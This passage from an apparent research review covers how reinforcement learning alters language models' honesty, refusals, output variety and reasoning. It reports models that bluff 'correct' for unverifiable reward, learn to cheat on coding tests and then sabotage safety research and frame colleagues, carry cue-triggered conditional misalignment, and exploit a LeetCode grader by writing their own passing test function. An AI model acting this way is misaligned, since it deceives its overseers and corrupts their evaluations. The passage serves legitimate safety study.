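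Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the rule on grade-school maths with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty for a wrong answer is about 2.3 points. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended both runs claiming ignorance of almost everything. With a penalty of about 3, slightly above break-even, it kept answering in the only run they tried. They attribute this to the model becoming more accurate during training, which raises the break-even point.

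The penalty for wrong answers has to be large enough to stop the guessing but not so large that the model refuses to try. The study measured the share of problems the model answered. This does not show whether the model learned to do what a user would want, which is to decline the problems it would have got wrong.

### A bluff that always pays

Bottman and Oblomkov mostly studied a different kind of dishonesty, in which the model is rewarded for a claim that nobody can check. The model reads a short Python function and answers whether it is correct. If it answers that the function is buggy, it must supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can test. A program cannot confirm that a function is correct, because passing some tests does not rule out a bug elsewhere. The model therefore receives a fixed reward b for answering "correct", whether or not that is true, and a reward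 r for a bug report whose input makes the function fail.

When a function has a bug, a model that bluffs by calling it correct always receives reward b, while a model that looks for the bug receives reward r with probability p. Bluffing has the higher expected reward whenever b is greater than p·r. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run in which p·r exceeded b ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Most runs in which p·r was less than b did end that way. The exceptions were runs in which p·r was only slightly less than b, and the model got better at proving its honest verdicts before it had stopped giving them.

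The researchers tested this explanation with a control on logic puzzles, where the model has to say whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. In the control, the honest verdict was rewarded at random, with the average reward held at its level from the start of training, so getting better at the puzzles earned nothing more. In nine matched pairs of runs below break-even, the model stayed honest in five of the runs with real checking and in none of the runs with random rewards.

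Raising the reward for honesty also has a limit. When the expected reward for reporting a bug was three times the reward for answering "correct", two code models caught most of the bugs. But after 100 training steps they called only 45% and 52% of sound functions correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. The models had developed a habit of answering "buggy", even for sound functions.

Before training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations to tell the two kinds of logic puzzle apart. In the models that later collapsed on these puzzles, the classifier still ranked a random pair, one of each kind, in the right order 92 to 99% of the time. The models could still make the distinction but had stopped reporting it. The same may be true of the maths models that no longer say "I don't know". Two of them recovered the habit quickly, which fits this explanation,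 but nobody took this measurement on the maths models. In the puzzle and code experiments, the models had learned to give honest verdicts through supervised fine-tuning just beforehand, so they had not inherited the habit from pretraining.

### Harmful requests after maths and code training

Models also learn to refuse harmful requests mostly in later training, since pretrained models have low refusal rates. Cho and colleagues tested whether RLVR weakens this habit. They sent 1,418 harmful requests, in five sets ranging from hate speech to physical danger, to Qwen2.5 models before and after training on maths or code. One automatic grader scored each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and another judged only whether it was harmful.

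On average, the harm score changed by −0.019 after RLVR, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.040 to 0.006, and the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. The harm score rose by 0.83 and the share of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points in two comparison models, which other groups had made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning.

The averages conceal a split between models. On the largest set, of 1,000 requests, the shares of harmful answers were as follows.

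| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | RLVR on maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
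| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already answered most harmful requests before training and so had little refusal to lose. In the other four RLVR runs, harmful answers rose by an average of 2.8 points. The largest rise was in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had the best record at the start. Its harmful answers rose by 5.8 points, nearly four times the standard error, though that model's results hardly changed on the four smaller sets. RLVR therefore did far less damage than SFT in these tests, but "no loss" is too strong a claim for the models that people would deploy.

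The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because the two SFT models had learned far more. Their scores on a hard competition exam rose from 13% to 60% and 53%, while RLVR raised the same starting model's score only to 17% and its score on easier maths by less than a point. Training that changes a model so little has little chance to do damage. The runs on pretrained Qwen2.5-7B are more informative, because that model's score on the same exam rose from 0.3% to 15.6% with only a small change in harmful answers. However, it had never had the refusal training that an assistant gets.

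The test is also limited because the graders counted harmful answers rather than refusals, so an off-topic reply would have counted in the model's favour. Another limit is that the prompts left out the usual chat markings and asked the model to think step by step. When the researchers changed this format, the harm scores changed.

However, Cho and colleagues themselves cite two 2025 studies as evidence that reinforcement learning, alone or combined with SFT, erodes safety. One is Cisco's security assessment of DeepSeek and other reasoning models. Because these are finished models, it is hard to say which stage of training made them less safe.

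Neither study trained its models on the situations it later tested. The maths runs with the hallucination problem contained no unanswerable questions, and the runs by Cho and colleagues contained no harmful requests. Yet admissions of ignorance nearly disappeared, while refusals of harmful requests mostly survived. This is because a model can answer any maths problem with "I don't know", and each time it does so in training, the reward scores it below a lucky guess. Models almost never refuse a maths problem on moral grounds, so the reward has virtually no such refusals to score and cannot reduce them directly. Any loss of refusals must come through side effects on shared parameters.

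If this is right, reinforcement learning should weaken refusals when it rewards tasks where refusing sometimes seems appropriate. For example, an agent rewarded for completing penetration tests would get no reward for declining one. None of the runs that Cho and colleagues studied used such a reward.

Models do refuse more often when refusals are rewarded. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, describe the usual method of supervised fine-tuning on safe answers followed by RLVR with a point for each safe reply. Attempts to trick the models into harmful answers succeeded less often after each stage. The researchers then asked the same models to judge whether a given answer was safe. One model got steadily worse at this during training, and another stayed at about the level of random guessing. Training had rewarded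 safe answers but not an understanding of why they were safe. Without that understanding, a model has little to rely on except habit when a request takes a form that training did not cover.

### What follows when a model learns to cheat

The third result concerns conduct that seems far removed from anything the reward scored. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from its own production environments in which a shortcut could pass the tests without solving the problem. The models learned about the shortcuts from a hint in the prompt or from synthetic documents added to their training text. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research on other tasks.

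The reward never scored any of this. A model fixing code has no opportunity to sabotage safety research, so the covariance between the reward and that behaviour is zero within the training prompts. The formula therefore predicts no change, just as it does for refusals after maths training. But here the rewarded behaviour was cheating, which may go together with other kinds of deception in human text, as skipping backups may go with hiding mistakes.

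Anthropic's most effective remedy supports this explanation. During training, researchers told the model in its prompt that the shortcut was acceptable. The model received the same reward and learned the same cheating, but it did not develop the broader misconduct. Taking a shortcut with permission is not evidence of a dishonest character, just as writing insecure code for someone who asks for it is not.

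Jose and Stastny, working with Redwood Research, repeated the experiment on a larger open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct solutions would fail, and the prompt described the available shortcuts. They measured misconduct with an automated auditor, which tested the model in a range of scenarios, and with two fixed situations in which the model could gain by harming someone at a company. Their overall score averages ten such measures on a scale from 0 to 1.

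The model's misconduct score rose as it learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Across five runs, models that had cheated without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had cheated with permission scored about the same as models that had never cheated.

They then tried giving the permission before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model praised such cheating, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating when shown it. After the same reinforcement learning, its misconduct score was between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

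Jose and Stastny suspect that pretraining had linked cheating to bad character too firmly for the documents to undo. A second experiment fits this view. They wrote documents associating cheating with a style of moral reasoning that judges acts by their consequences, and the model adopted that style after learning to cheat. The new association affected the model's later behaviour, although the attempt to replace the old one had failed. They caution that they used one model and one environment, and that developers could train on far more documents.

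The UK's AI Security Institute found a weaker effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family (20 and 120 billion). The prompts described the shortcuts and told the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them under most settings.

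The misconduct that followed was inconsistent. In the runs with prompts, the highest overall rates were between 4% and 6.4%, mostly from the same two company scenarios that Jose and Stastny later used. The largest model showed hardly any increase. When the models learned about the shortcuts from documents instead, one run of the smallest model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, but that model's misconduct also rose slightly in a control run where the shortcuts did not work. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from the documents. The researchers also accidentally ran a version with both the documents and the prompts, and the 120-billion-parameter model's misconduct fell.

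Permission did not clearly help, either. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on the 7-billion-parameter model, with one run each. On the two company scenarios, the highest rates of misconduct came from runs whose prompts commented on cheating. These runs used a fairly strong KL penalty, and the researchers later found that misconduct tends to be greater without one, so there may have been little spillover for permission to prevent.

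The figures from the two groups aren't directly comparable. Jose and Stastny's score included milder faults, such as behaviour that the grader found disappointing, while Golechha and colleagues replaced the original graders with a strict one that counted only clear ill intent. The tasks also differed, which could matter. When the tests were made wrong, models could score only by cheating, so every model that learned the task learned to cheat. Model size alone does not explain the pattern, since the effect was strong at 70 billion parameters and almost absent at 120 billion. OpenAI had already put its models through full post-training, which may have made their good conduct harder to undo.

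The honest, cooperative behaviour towards colleagues that the models lost in these experiments is, like refusal, mostly trained in, since human text also contains dishonest and uncooperative behaviour. The models appear to have inherited the link between one kind of misconduct and another. The spillover therefore differs from the loss of "I don't know", where the reward acted directly on the habit that disappeared.

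*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, trained models in four environments with built-in loopholes, such as a score field that the model could alter. The exploits they learned transferred to other tasks only to a limited extent. In several cases, exploits were harder to remove when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had copied them from another model through SFT. Sometimes a model's ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while it cheated, so developers who tracked only that performance would have missed the cheating.

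The remedy of giving permission may also hide problems. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave misconduct that appears only when the prompt contains particular cues. A model that behaves well on standard tests might misbehave when a user's request resembles its training prompts. Testing for this requires repeating the before-and-after comparison with prompts worded like those used in training, as well as with neutral ones.

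## Tests before and after reinforcement learning: knowledge, variety and readable reasoning

Tests of honesty and refusal each check whether a particular habit survives training. Other studies compare models more broadly, measuring what they know, how they behave by default, and how much their answers vary between attempts. Several compare SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, so they can help show which stage of training causes a loss.

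### Answers that go from right to wrong

A model can forget a good deal while its average score stays the same, because newly correct answers can offset lost ones. For example, learning the name of one American president can hide the fact that the model has forgotten another. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models question by question, and counts an answer as forgotten if it was right before a stage of training and wrong afterwards.

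Most of their tests were multiple-choice, so some answers change only because the model was guessing. Suppose a model scores 70 out of 100 on four-option questions both before and after training, but 15 right answers have become wrong and 15 wrong ones have become right. Random guessing gives about three wrong answers for every right one, so the 30 errors before training imply about 10 lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues multiply these 10 by the 30% error rate after training and subtract the resulting 3 from the 15 answers that became wrong, which leaves 12 forgotten answers.

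This correction is probably too small, because it assumes that questions the model guessed before training are no harder for it afterwards than the others. If the model knew the same 60 answers after training and guessed afresh at the other 40, an average of 7.5 of its 10 lucky guesses would turn wrong. The correction removes only 3 of those changes, so a model that has forgotten nothing can show a few points of measured forgetting.

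Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. Turning a pretrained model into an assistant improved maths but caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training pretrained models to reason caused similar forgetting and larger gains in maths and logic. Further training of assistant models on a small set of worked reasoning changed little in either direction, and larger sets gave mixed results. Models trained on code alone forgot a lot, while models trained on several subjects forgot less.

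The study did not separate reinforcement learning from SFT because their results looked similar. Intellect-2, an assistant model trained further with reinforcement learning, forgot almost nothing, but the researchers suspect that this training had hardly changed it.

Some of the forgetting was a failure to answer in the required format. Models trained on code wrapped their answers in Python, or gave a number when the test required the letter beside it. Harmon and colleagues accept that their measure can count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but no longer produces it when asked. The losses on culture are the most closely related to human conventions, though a model that answers fewer questions about a custom correctly may still follow it.

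### Learning from the model's own answers

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning. They trained each of four small assistant models on one task at a time: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each trained model on the other two tasks, as well as on competition maths and two sets of safety prompts. A much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote the example answers for SFT. For reinforcement learning, they used RLVR with the GRPO algorithm.

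The table gives the results for the two larger models, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and training task | Gain on the task, SFT | Loss elsewhere, SFT | Gain on the task, GRPO | Loss elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
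| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

This comparison is fairer than the one by Cho and colleagues, in which the SFT models had learned far more than the RLVR models. Here reinforcement learning gained more than SFT on the training task in three of the six cases and still did much less damage elsewhere.

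Chen and colleagues credit the difference to *on-policy* data, meaning answers the model writes during training. They tested two other explanations. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instructions. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't judge each answer against others in a group as GRPO does, learned less than GRPO but forgot about as little in most cases. SFT still caused heavy forgetting when it used examples the model had written once, before training began, but when the model wrote new examples at the start of every pass through the data, SFT forgot no more than GRPO, or only slightly more.

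Their simulation illustrates the reason, using one bell curve for what the model can already do and another for the new task. If the model's behaviour is a single curve, it has to leave the old task to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning loses slightly more of the old task than SFT does. If the model starts with two curves, one on the old task and one near the new task, reinforcement learning loses less than SFT. It moves the second curve into place and leaves the first alone, while SFT stretches the second curve and then takes probability from the first to cover the new examples.

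The same difference appears when a model is trained on an ordinary sum. If the model gets the sum right on every attempt, all its answers earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't favor any of them over the others. SFT on a larger model's answer still changes the parameters to make that answer's wording more likely, which may also affect other tasks.

Chen and colleagues compared average scores, so a loss of zero could mean that a model forgot as many answers as it learned, the problem that Harmon and colleagues set out to avoid. The tests outside the training task also mostly measured ability rather than habits. Learning from its own answers protects a model from side effects, but a reward can still change a habit directly. The models that stopped saying "I don't know" after maths training had also learned from their own answers.

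### What accuracy tests miss

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured a wider range of behaviour. They further trained seven assistant models, with up to 80 billion parameters, on mixtures that included legal or medical data, then compared each with its starting version on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, one Qwen model with 80 billion parameters improved slightly on the usual measures, gaining 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on a test of following instructions, but its results in languages other than English fell by 16.4%.

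SFT caused the largest changes, and they differed greatly between model families. The table shows averages for each family after SFT on legal data, relative to the starting models.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting such as lists, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Coverage of relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
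| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Preference training did far less harm than SFT. The researchers used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Under matched conditions, DPO caused an average loss of 2.7%, compared with 12.7% for SFT. Applying DPO after SFT also recovered some of the loss. For Llama, coverage went from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it. In a smaller test, GRPO caused about as much loss on average as DPO, but some models lost more reliability in following formats and procedures.

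Several of these changes are not clearly losses. Shorter answers with fewer emojis may suit a lawyer. Gemma models became 54.9% less willing to attempt requests that lacked necessary details, with refusals accounting for most of the drop. Thede and colleagues count this as forgetting, although declining an incomplete request resembles the admission of ignorance that maths training removed. The decline in accurate citation, a craft standard, is a clearer loss. After SFT, citation scores fell by between 4.6% and 8.2% in all three model families.

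The starting models had already been trained as assistants, so these tests cannot separate habits inherited from human text from habits that developers trained into the models. Bulleted lists and a willingness to attempt almost anything probably come in large part from earlier post-training.

### Where answers become less varied

A pretrained model gives much more varied answers to the same question than a finished assistant does. To find out which stage of training reduces the variety, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt from 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the pretrained model's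 variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | | | −7% | 93% |

SFT removed most of the variety. The Think model's SFT used about 2.3 million answers written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model's SFT started from the narrowed Think model but drew on more sources, and the model regained some variety before DPO removed much of it again. Part of the loss during SFT may come from another model's reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek-R1 went through a great deal of it before writing its examples.

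The small average effect of RLVR needs some qualification. On grade-school maths, the six RL-Zero models were right on 50 to 61% of first attempts, against 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think. As in the tests by Cho and colleagues, the training achieved little, so it had little chance to do damage. RLVR's effect was small on average but strongest on these maths problems, where the Instruct model's RLVR stage alone removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety as the model settled on one way of solving them.

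Some narrowing is the removal of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the lost variety was also missing from the correct answers, so most of the narrowing there was not just the removal of mistakes. The figure was 57 to 64% in maths, 38% on one programming test and under 10% on another, where the finished models had mainly stopped producing wrong programs.

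In some tasks, less variety also came with better work. The finished models' short stories varied 63% less in meaning than the pretrained model's, but an automated judge preferred them more than 97% of the time. On questions about contested values, the Think model lost 78% of its variety. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which opinions had disappeared, because they measured only how much the answers differed, not what they argued.

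### Losing the other side of an argument

Dierking and colleagues could measure which opinions disappeared because they chose the opinions that training would favour. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models on multiple-choice questions to prefer one side, using SFT on three models, DPO on one and RLHF on one. In the SFT tests, they trained each model separately for each side of six such differences, for a total of twelve runs per model.

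They distinguish the view a model expresses by default from its ability to express another when asked. An assistant that suggests a recipe with meat is still useful to a vegan if it changes the recipe on request. Under SFT, models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after training on a small fraction of the data. They also took that side in areas of life that the training questions had left out, and when answering in their own words. With more training, they became worse at giving the opposite answer when the prompt described that view and told them to follow it. RLHF and DPO produced both effects.

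A model might understand the other view but refuse to express it, or might no longer be able to tell which answer matches it. Dierking and colleagues tested this by describing a view and asking the model which of two answers matched it. Accuracy fell at about the same rate as the ability to follow the view, and most failures to follow it occurred on questions where the model could not pick the matching answer.

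However, Llama models that had almost entirely lost the ability recovered it after brief training to match answers to views. The researchers did not tell them to adopt either view. Both abilities rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained default. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice with that wording.

The same test would be useful for precautions. A coding model that no longer copies a database by default, but does so on request, has lost less than a model that cannot identify the more careful of two procedures. These experiments do not show that ordinary RLVR has this effect, because every training question rewarded one set of values, whereas a maths checker rewards neither individualism nor collectivism. Training with a maths checker may still give a model a preference through its shared parameters.

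### Settling on one procedure

An experiment with a checker for final answers shows more directly how a narrow reward affects ways of working that it does not score. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so that they knew what the training text contained. The text included general mathematics and up to three collections of worked problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM gave its solutions as Python programs, another collection used code in a different style, and the third used ordinary prose. The researchers then applied RLVR on grade-school maths problems and tracked the format of the models' answers.

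The models soon settled on one format, whatever the mixture. A small model that had been trained on all three wrote almost nothing but TinyGSM-style programs by the end of the first pass through the training problems. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose, but by the end of training the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen.

Reward training did not always favor the format that was initially most common or most accurate. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the second code style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, then switched to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. When the researchers doubled the amount of the second style in pretraining, the initial shares stayed similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but the model settled on the second style and ended up less accurate than with the original mix. The larger model, pretrained on all three collections,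 settled on prose, which was initially its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM.

The reweighting formula can account for part of this. With a pass-or-fail reward, it keeps correct answers in their original proportions, so a model that could select correct answers freely would not settle on one format. If TinyGSM answers had been right three times as often as the other style on every problem, their share would have risen from 28% to about 58%, with the other style making up most of the rest. Complete convergence makes more sense if the model cannot tell in advance which of its answers will be right, as with the jobs on the shared server, because changing to a more reliable format is then the easiest way to increase its reward. With the main runs' penalty of β = 0.001, an accuracy advantage of five percentage points multiplies the odds of the better format by exp(50). With β ten times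 as large, the factor is only about 150. In that experiment, some prose answers survived and single-attempt accuracy was about the same.

The formula does not explain why a model would end up using a less accurate format. Chance in the early batches may have determined the format, or the favoured format may have been easier to improve. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model favoured prose because it had more capacity to solve problems that way.

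Reward training also strengthened conventions that did not improve the score. Zhao and colleagues pretrained another small model on TinyGSM alone. TinyGSM programs usually begin with a note that repeats the question, and they contain no other comments. During reward training, the model followed both conventions more often and settled on one kind of quotation mark for the note. These details probably became more regular because they belonged to a style that worked.

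This can be true even though Olmo models kept 93% of their variety after reinforcement learning alone. That figure measures variety in the meaning of answers, averaged over 15 tasks, including summaries and stories that most of the rewards did not address. Zhao and colleagues looked at the format of answers to the kind of problem that the reward scored. A model can settle on one procedure for maths while its stories stay as varied as before.

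### Reasoning that only the model needs to read

Writing in one language, with words that other people understand, is a convention. A language model starts with human languages, but when a reward scores only the final answer, only the model itself needs to understand its reasoning, so the reasoning does not have to stay in those languages.

The best-known sign of drift is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, without SFT first. Harmon and colleagues noticed something similar in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a maths model trained with GRPO, which sometimes produced random text in several languages. But this happened when the model failed to follow the prompts in their tests, which covered far more than maths. Random text on unfamiliar tasks does not necessarily mean that a model has developed a private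 way of reasoning.

Reasoning that mixes two languages is still readable to someone who knows both. The mixing may even help the model, if one language has a shorter or more familiar term for an idea.

A weak KL penalty would hardly discourage switching languages. Suppose the pretrained model would switch at a certain point once in 10,000 times. Switching there adds 9.2 nats of divergence, and continuing in the new language adds little more, because the pretrained model would also tend to continue in it. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.009 points, so switching increases the total reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point. Without a penalty, any improvement is enough. If the languages work equally well, the reward doesn't favor switching, and any drift would have to come from chance or from side effects of other changes.

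*Echo Chamber* offers some evidence against drift. Its reward depended only on the final answer, so the models could write their solutions in any form. They settled on formats from their pretraining data, and the larger one moved from code towards ordinary prose. But these were small models solving short problems. Their solutions gave little opportunity for a new shorthand to develop, and prose and code already worked.

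The reasoning of the Olmo 3 Think model affects its answers. When Karouzos and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning first, its accuracy fell by 18% on grade-school maths and by 32% on a programming test. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve the score by changing the reasoning. The reasoning has to remain useful to the model, which learned to use text from human writing, and this may slow any drift from human conventions. It does not guarantee that a person could follow the result. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety only in the final answers, after removing the reasoning, so those measurements do not show whether the reasoning drifted.

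### Lost habits and narrower output

These changes count as losses of inherited habits only if the habits came from the pretraining data and the model now follows them less often. Forgotten answers are mostly lost knowledge, or a failure to produce it in the required form. The changes in length and formatting that Thede and colleagues found mostly affect assistant habits. Citing sources well is closer to a human craft standard, but SFT caused most of the measured decline in it.

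Much of the lost variety is only narrower output. A model that stops writing wrong programs has lost nothing useful, and a model that tells only one good kind of story may still follow every convention of storytelling. A model loses a habit when the discarded answers contained something that the remaining ones lack, such as a minority opinion or a precaution that few people take. The average distance between answers does not measure this kind of loss. Dierking and colleagues did observe it when their models stopped expressing views they had expressed before, but the developers had chosen a reward that directly opposed those views.

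The model's choice of procedure is the best-supported example of RLVR removing inherited ways of working that were not part of its reward. But in that case other language models had written the solutions used as pretraining data, so the lost formats were not human customs. Mixed-language reasoning would be a truer case of a lost human convention and would affect anyone who checks a model's reasoning, but the evidence that the reward causes it is much weaker.

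## Experiments that vary the strength of the KL penalty

Most of the language-model studies so far trained with one value of β, or with no penalty, and compared the trained model with the starting model. Experiments that vary β and keep the rest of the training fixed show more directly what the penalty does. Nearly all of these experiments measure the quality of summaries, maths answers or code, so they provide only indirect evidence about human precautions.

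### From melodies to summaries

In 2017 Natasha Jaques and colleagues started with a network trained on recorded melodies to predict the next note. They then rewarded it for following some rules of music theory, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. These rules cover only a little of what makes a tune sound like music, so to preserve the rest, they added a KL term that penalized the network for departing from its original version. The driving anchor later used the same approach.

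Developers of language models then used the penalty mainly to keep the reward model's scores reliable. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The reward model was reliable only for summaries like those people had compared, and the penalty kept the language model's summaries close to them. The researchers also trained versions that moved different distances from the starting model. As the distance grew, the reward model predicted steady improvement, but people's ratings rose and then fell, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) calls reward over-optimisation.

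Gao, Schulman and Hilton traced the curve more closely in work published in 2023. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Under reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score followed

change in gold score = d · (a − b · ln d),

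where a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model. The score peaks at ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting level at ln d = a/b. The divergence is d², so a model that has moved e², or about 7.4, times as many nats as the best one has lost everything it gained.

When they varied the KL penalty, the gold score at a given divergence stayed about the same. The penalty slowed the model's divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues interpret the finding the same way in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), writing that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance.

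### Why reasoning models dropped it

DAPO, a training recipe that ByteDance researchers published in 2025, left the penalty out. According to *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the reason is that the best policy may lie far from the starting model, and a fixed penalty keeps training from reaching it. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty, while Kimi's developers kept it to make training more stable. Nvidia's ProRL, another 2025 recipe, kept it too. Its developers started from a model that could already reason coherently and argued that the penalty helped such a model stay stable and varied during a long run.

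DAPO changed several other things at the same time, so its results don't isolate the effect of the penalty, but a comparison by Ackermann and colleagues does. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths with two kinds of reward: a rule-based check of the answer and its format, and a score from 1 to 5 from a small language model that could see the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on test problems. Gradient regularization is the researchers' substitute for the penalty.

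| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule-based check | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, rule-based check | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5B, language-model judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, language-model judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability when it trained without a penalty. Ackermann and colleagues found that the judge gave high scores to outputs with excessive brackets and new HTML tags. These results support the developers who dropped the penalty for maths, because the penalty mainly protected against a judge that a model can fool.

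A model can learn to neglect part of its work even when the checker is never wrong. Ackermann and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on harder competition problems with a rule-based reward, and grouped the test questions by how well the model had done on them at the start. Without a penalty, accuracy improved in every group over the first 250 steps. Between then and step 1,000, the four harder groups lost 0.9 to 2.3 points, while the easiest group gained another 0.9. These changes are small, but they are in the direction that most easily raises an average score.

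Training without a penalty can also collapse. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on conversation and on programming problems. With a fixed KL penalty, the model's divergence from its starting point soon levelled off, and so did its reward. Without one, the reward rose for a while and then dropped suddenly as the divergence shot up, which they describe as collapse into incoherent output.

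ProRL's KL penalty is weaker than it looks because its reference policy changes during training. Over a long run, the penalty can grow until it outweighs the reward, so ProRL replaces the reference with a copy of the current model when progress stalls. Ackermann and colleagues analysed how repeated resets affect the best policy. By the reweighting formula, i rounds multiply an output's probability by exp(i·g/β), where g is its reward. This is equivalent to one round with a penalty of β/i toward the original model.

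In the shared-server example, where copying the database lowers the chance of success by ten points, the model still makes the copy in 77% of outputs after one round at β = 0.1, 55% after two rounds, and 6% after five. A penalty with resets slows the loss of inherited habits but doesn't prevent it.

In practice, the path of training matters as well as its endpoint. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts and found no fixed β that did as well as resets. According to a larger reward model, its summaries beat the reference summaries in 78.1% of comparisons when training used resets and 62.2% when it used a fixed β. If resets were only a way to lower β, some lower β should have matched them.

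### A coding test with a loophole

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without the penalty when the reward had a known flaw. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. Each problem mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. The grader accepted any version of that function the model wrote, as long as it ran without an error, so an empty one earned 3 points, the same as a correct solution. The researchers ran each method three times, with 200 updates per run.

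They then checked the models' solutions against real tests, under the system prompt used in training and three others. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. They counted an answer as a hack if it passed a function it had defined itself but its solution was wrong.

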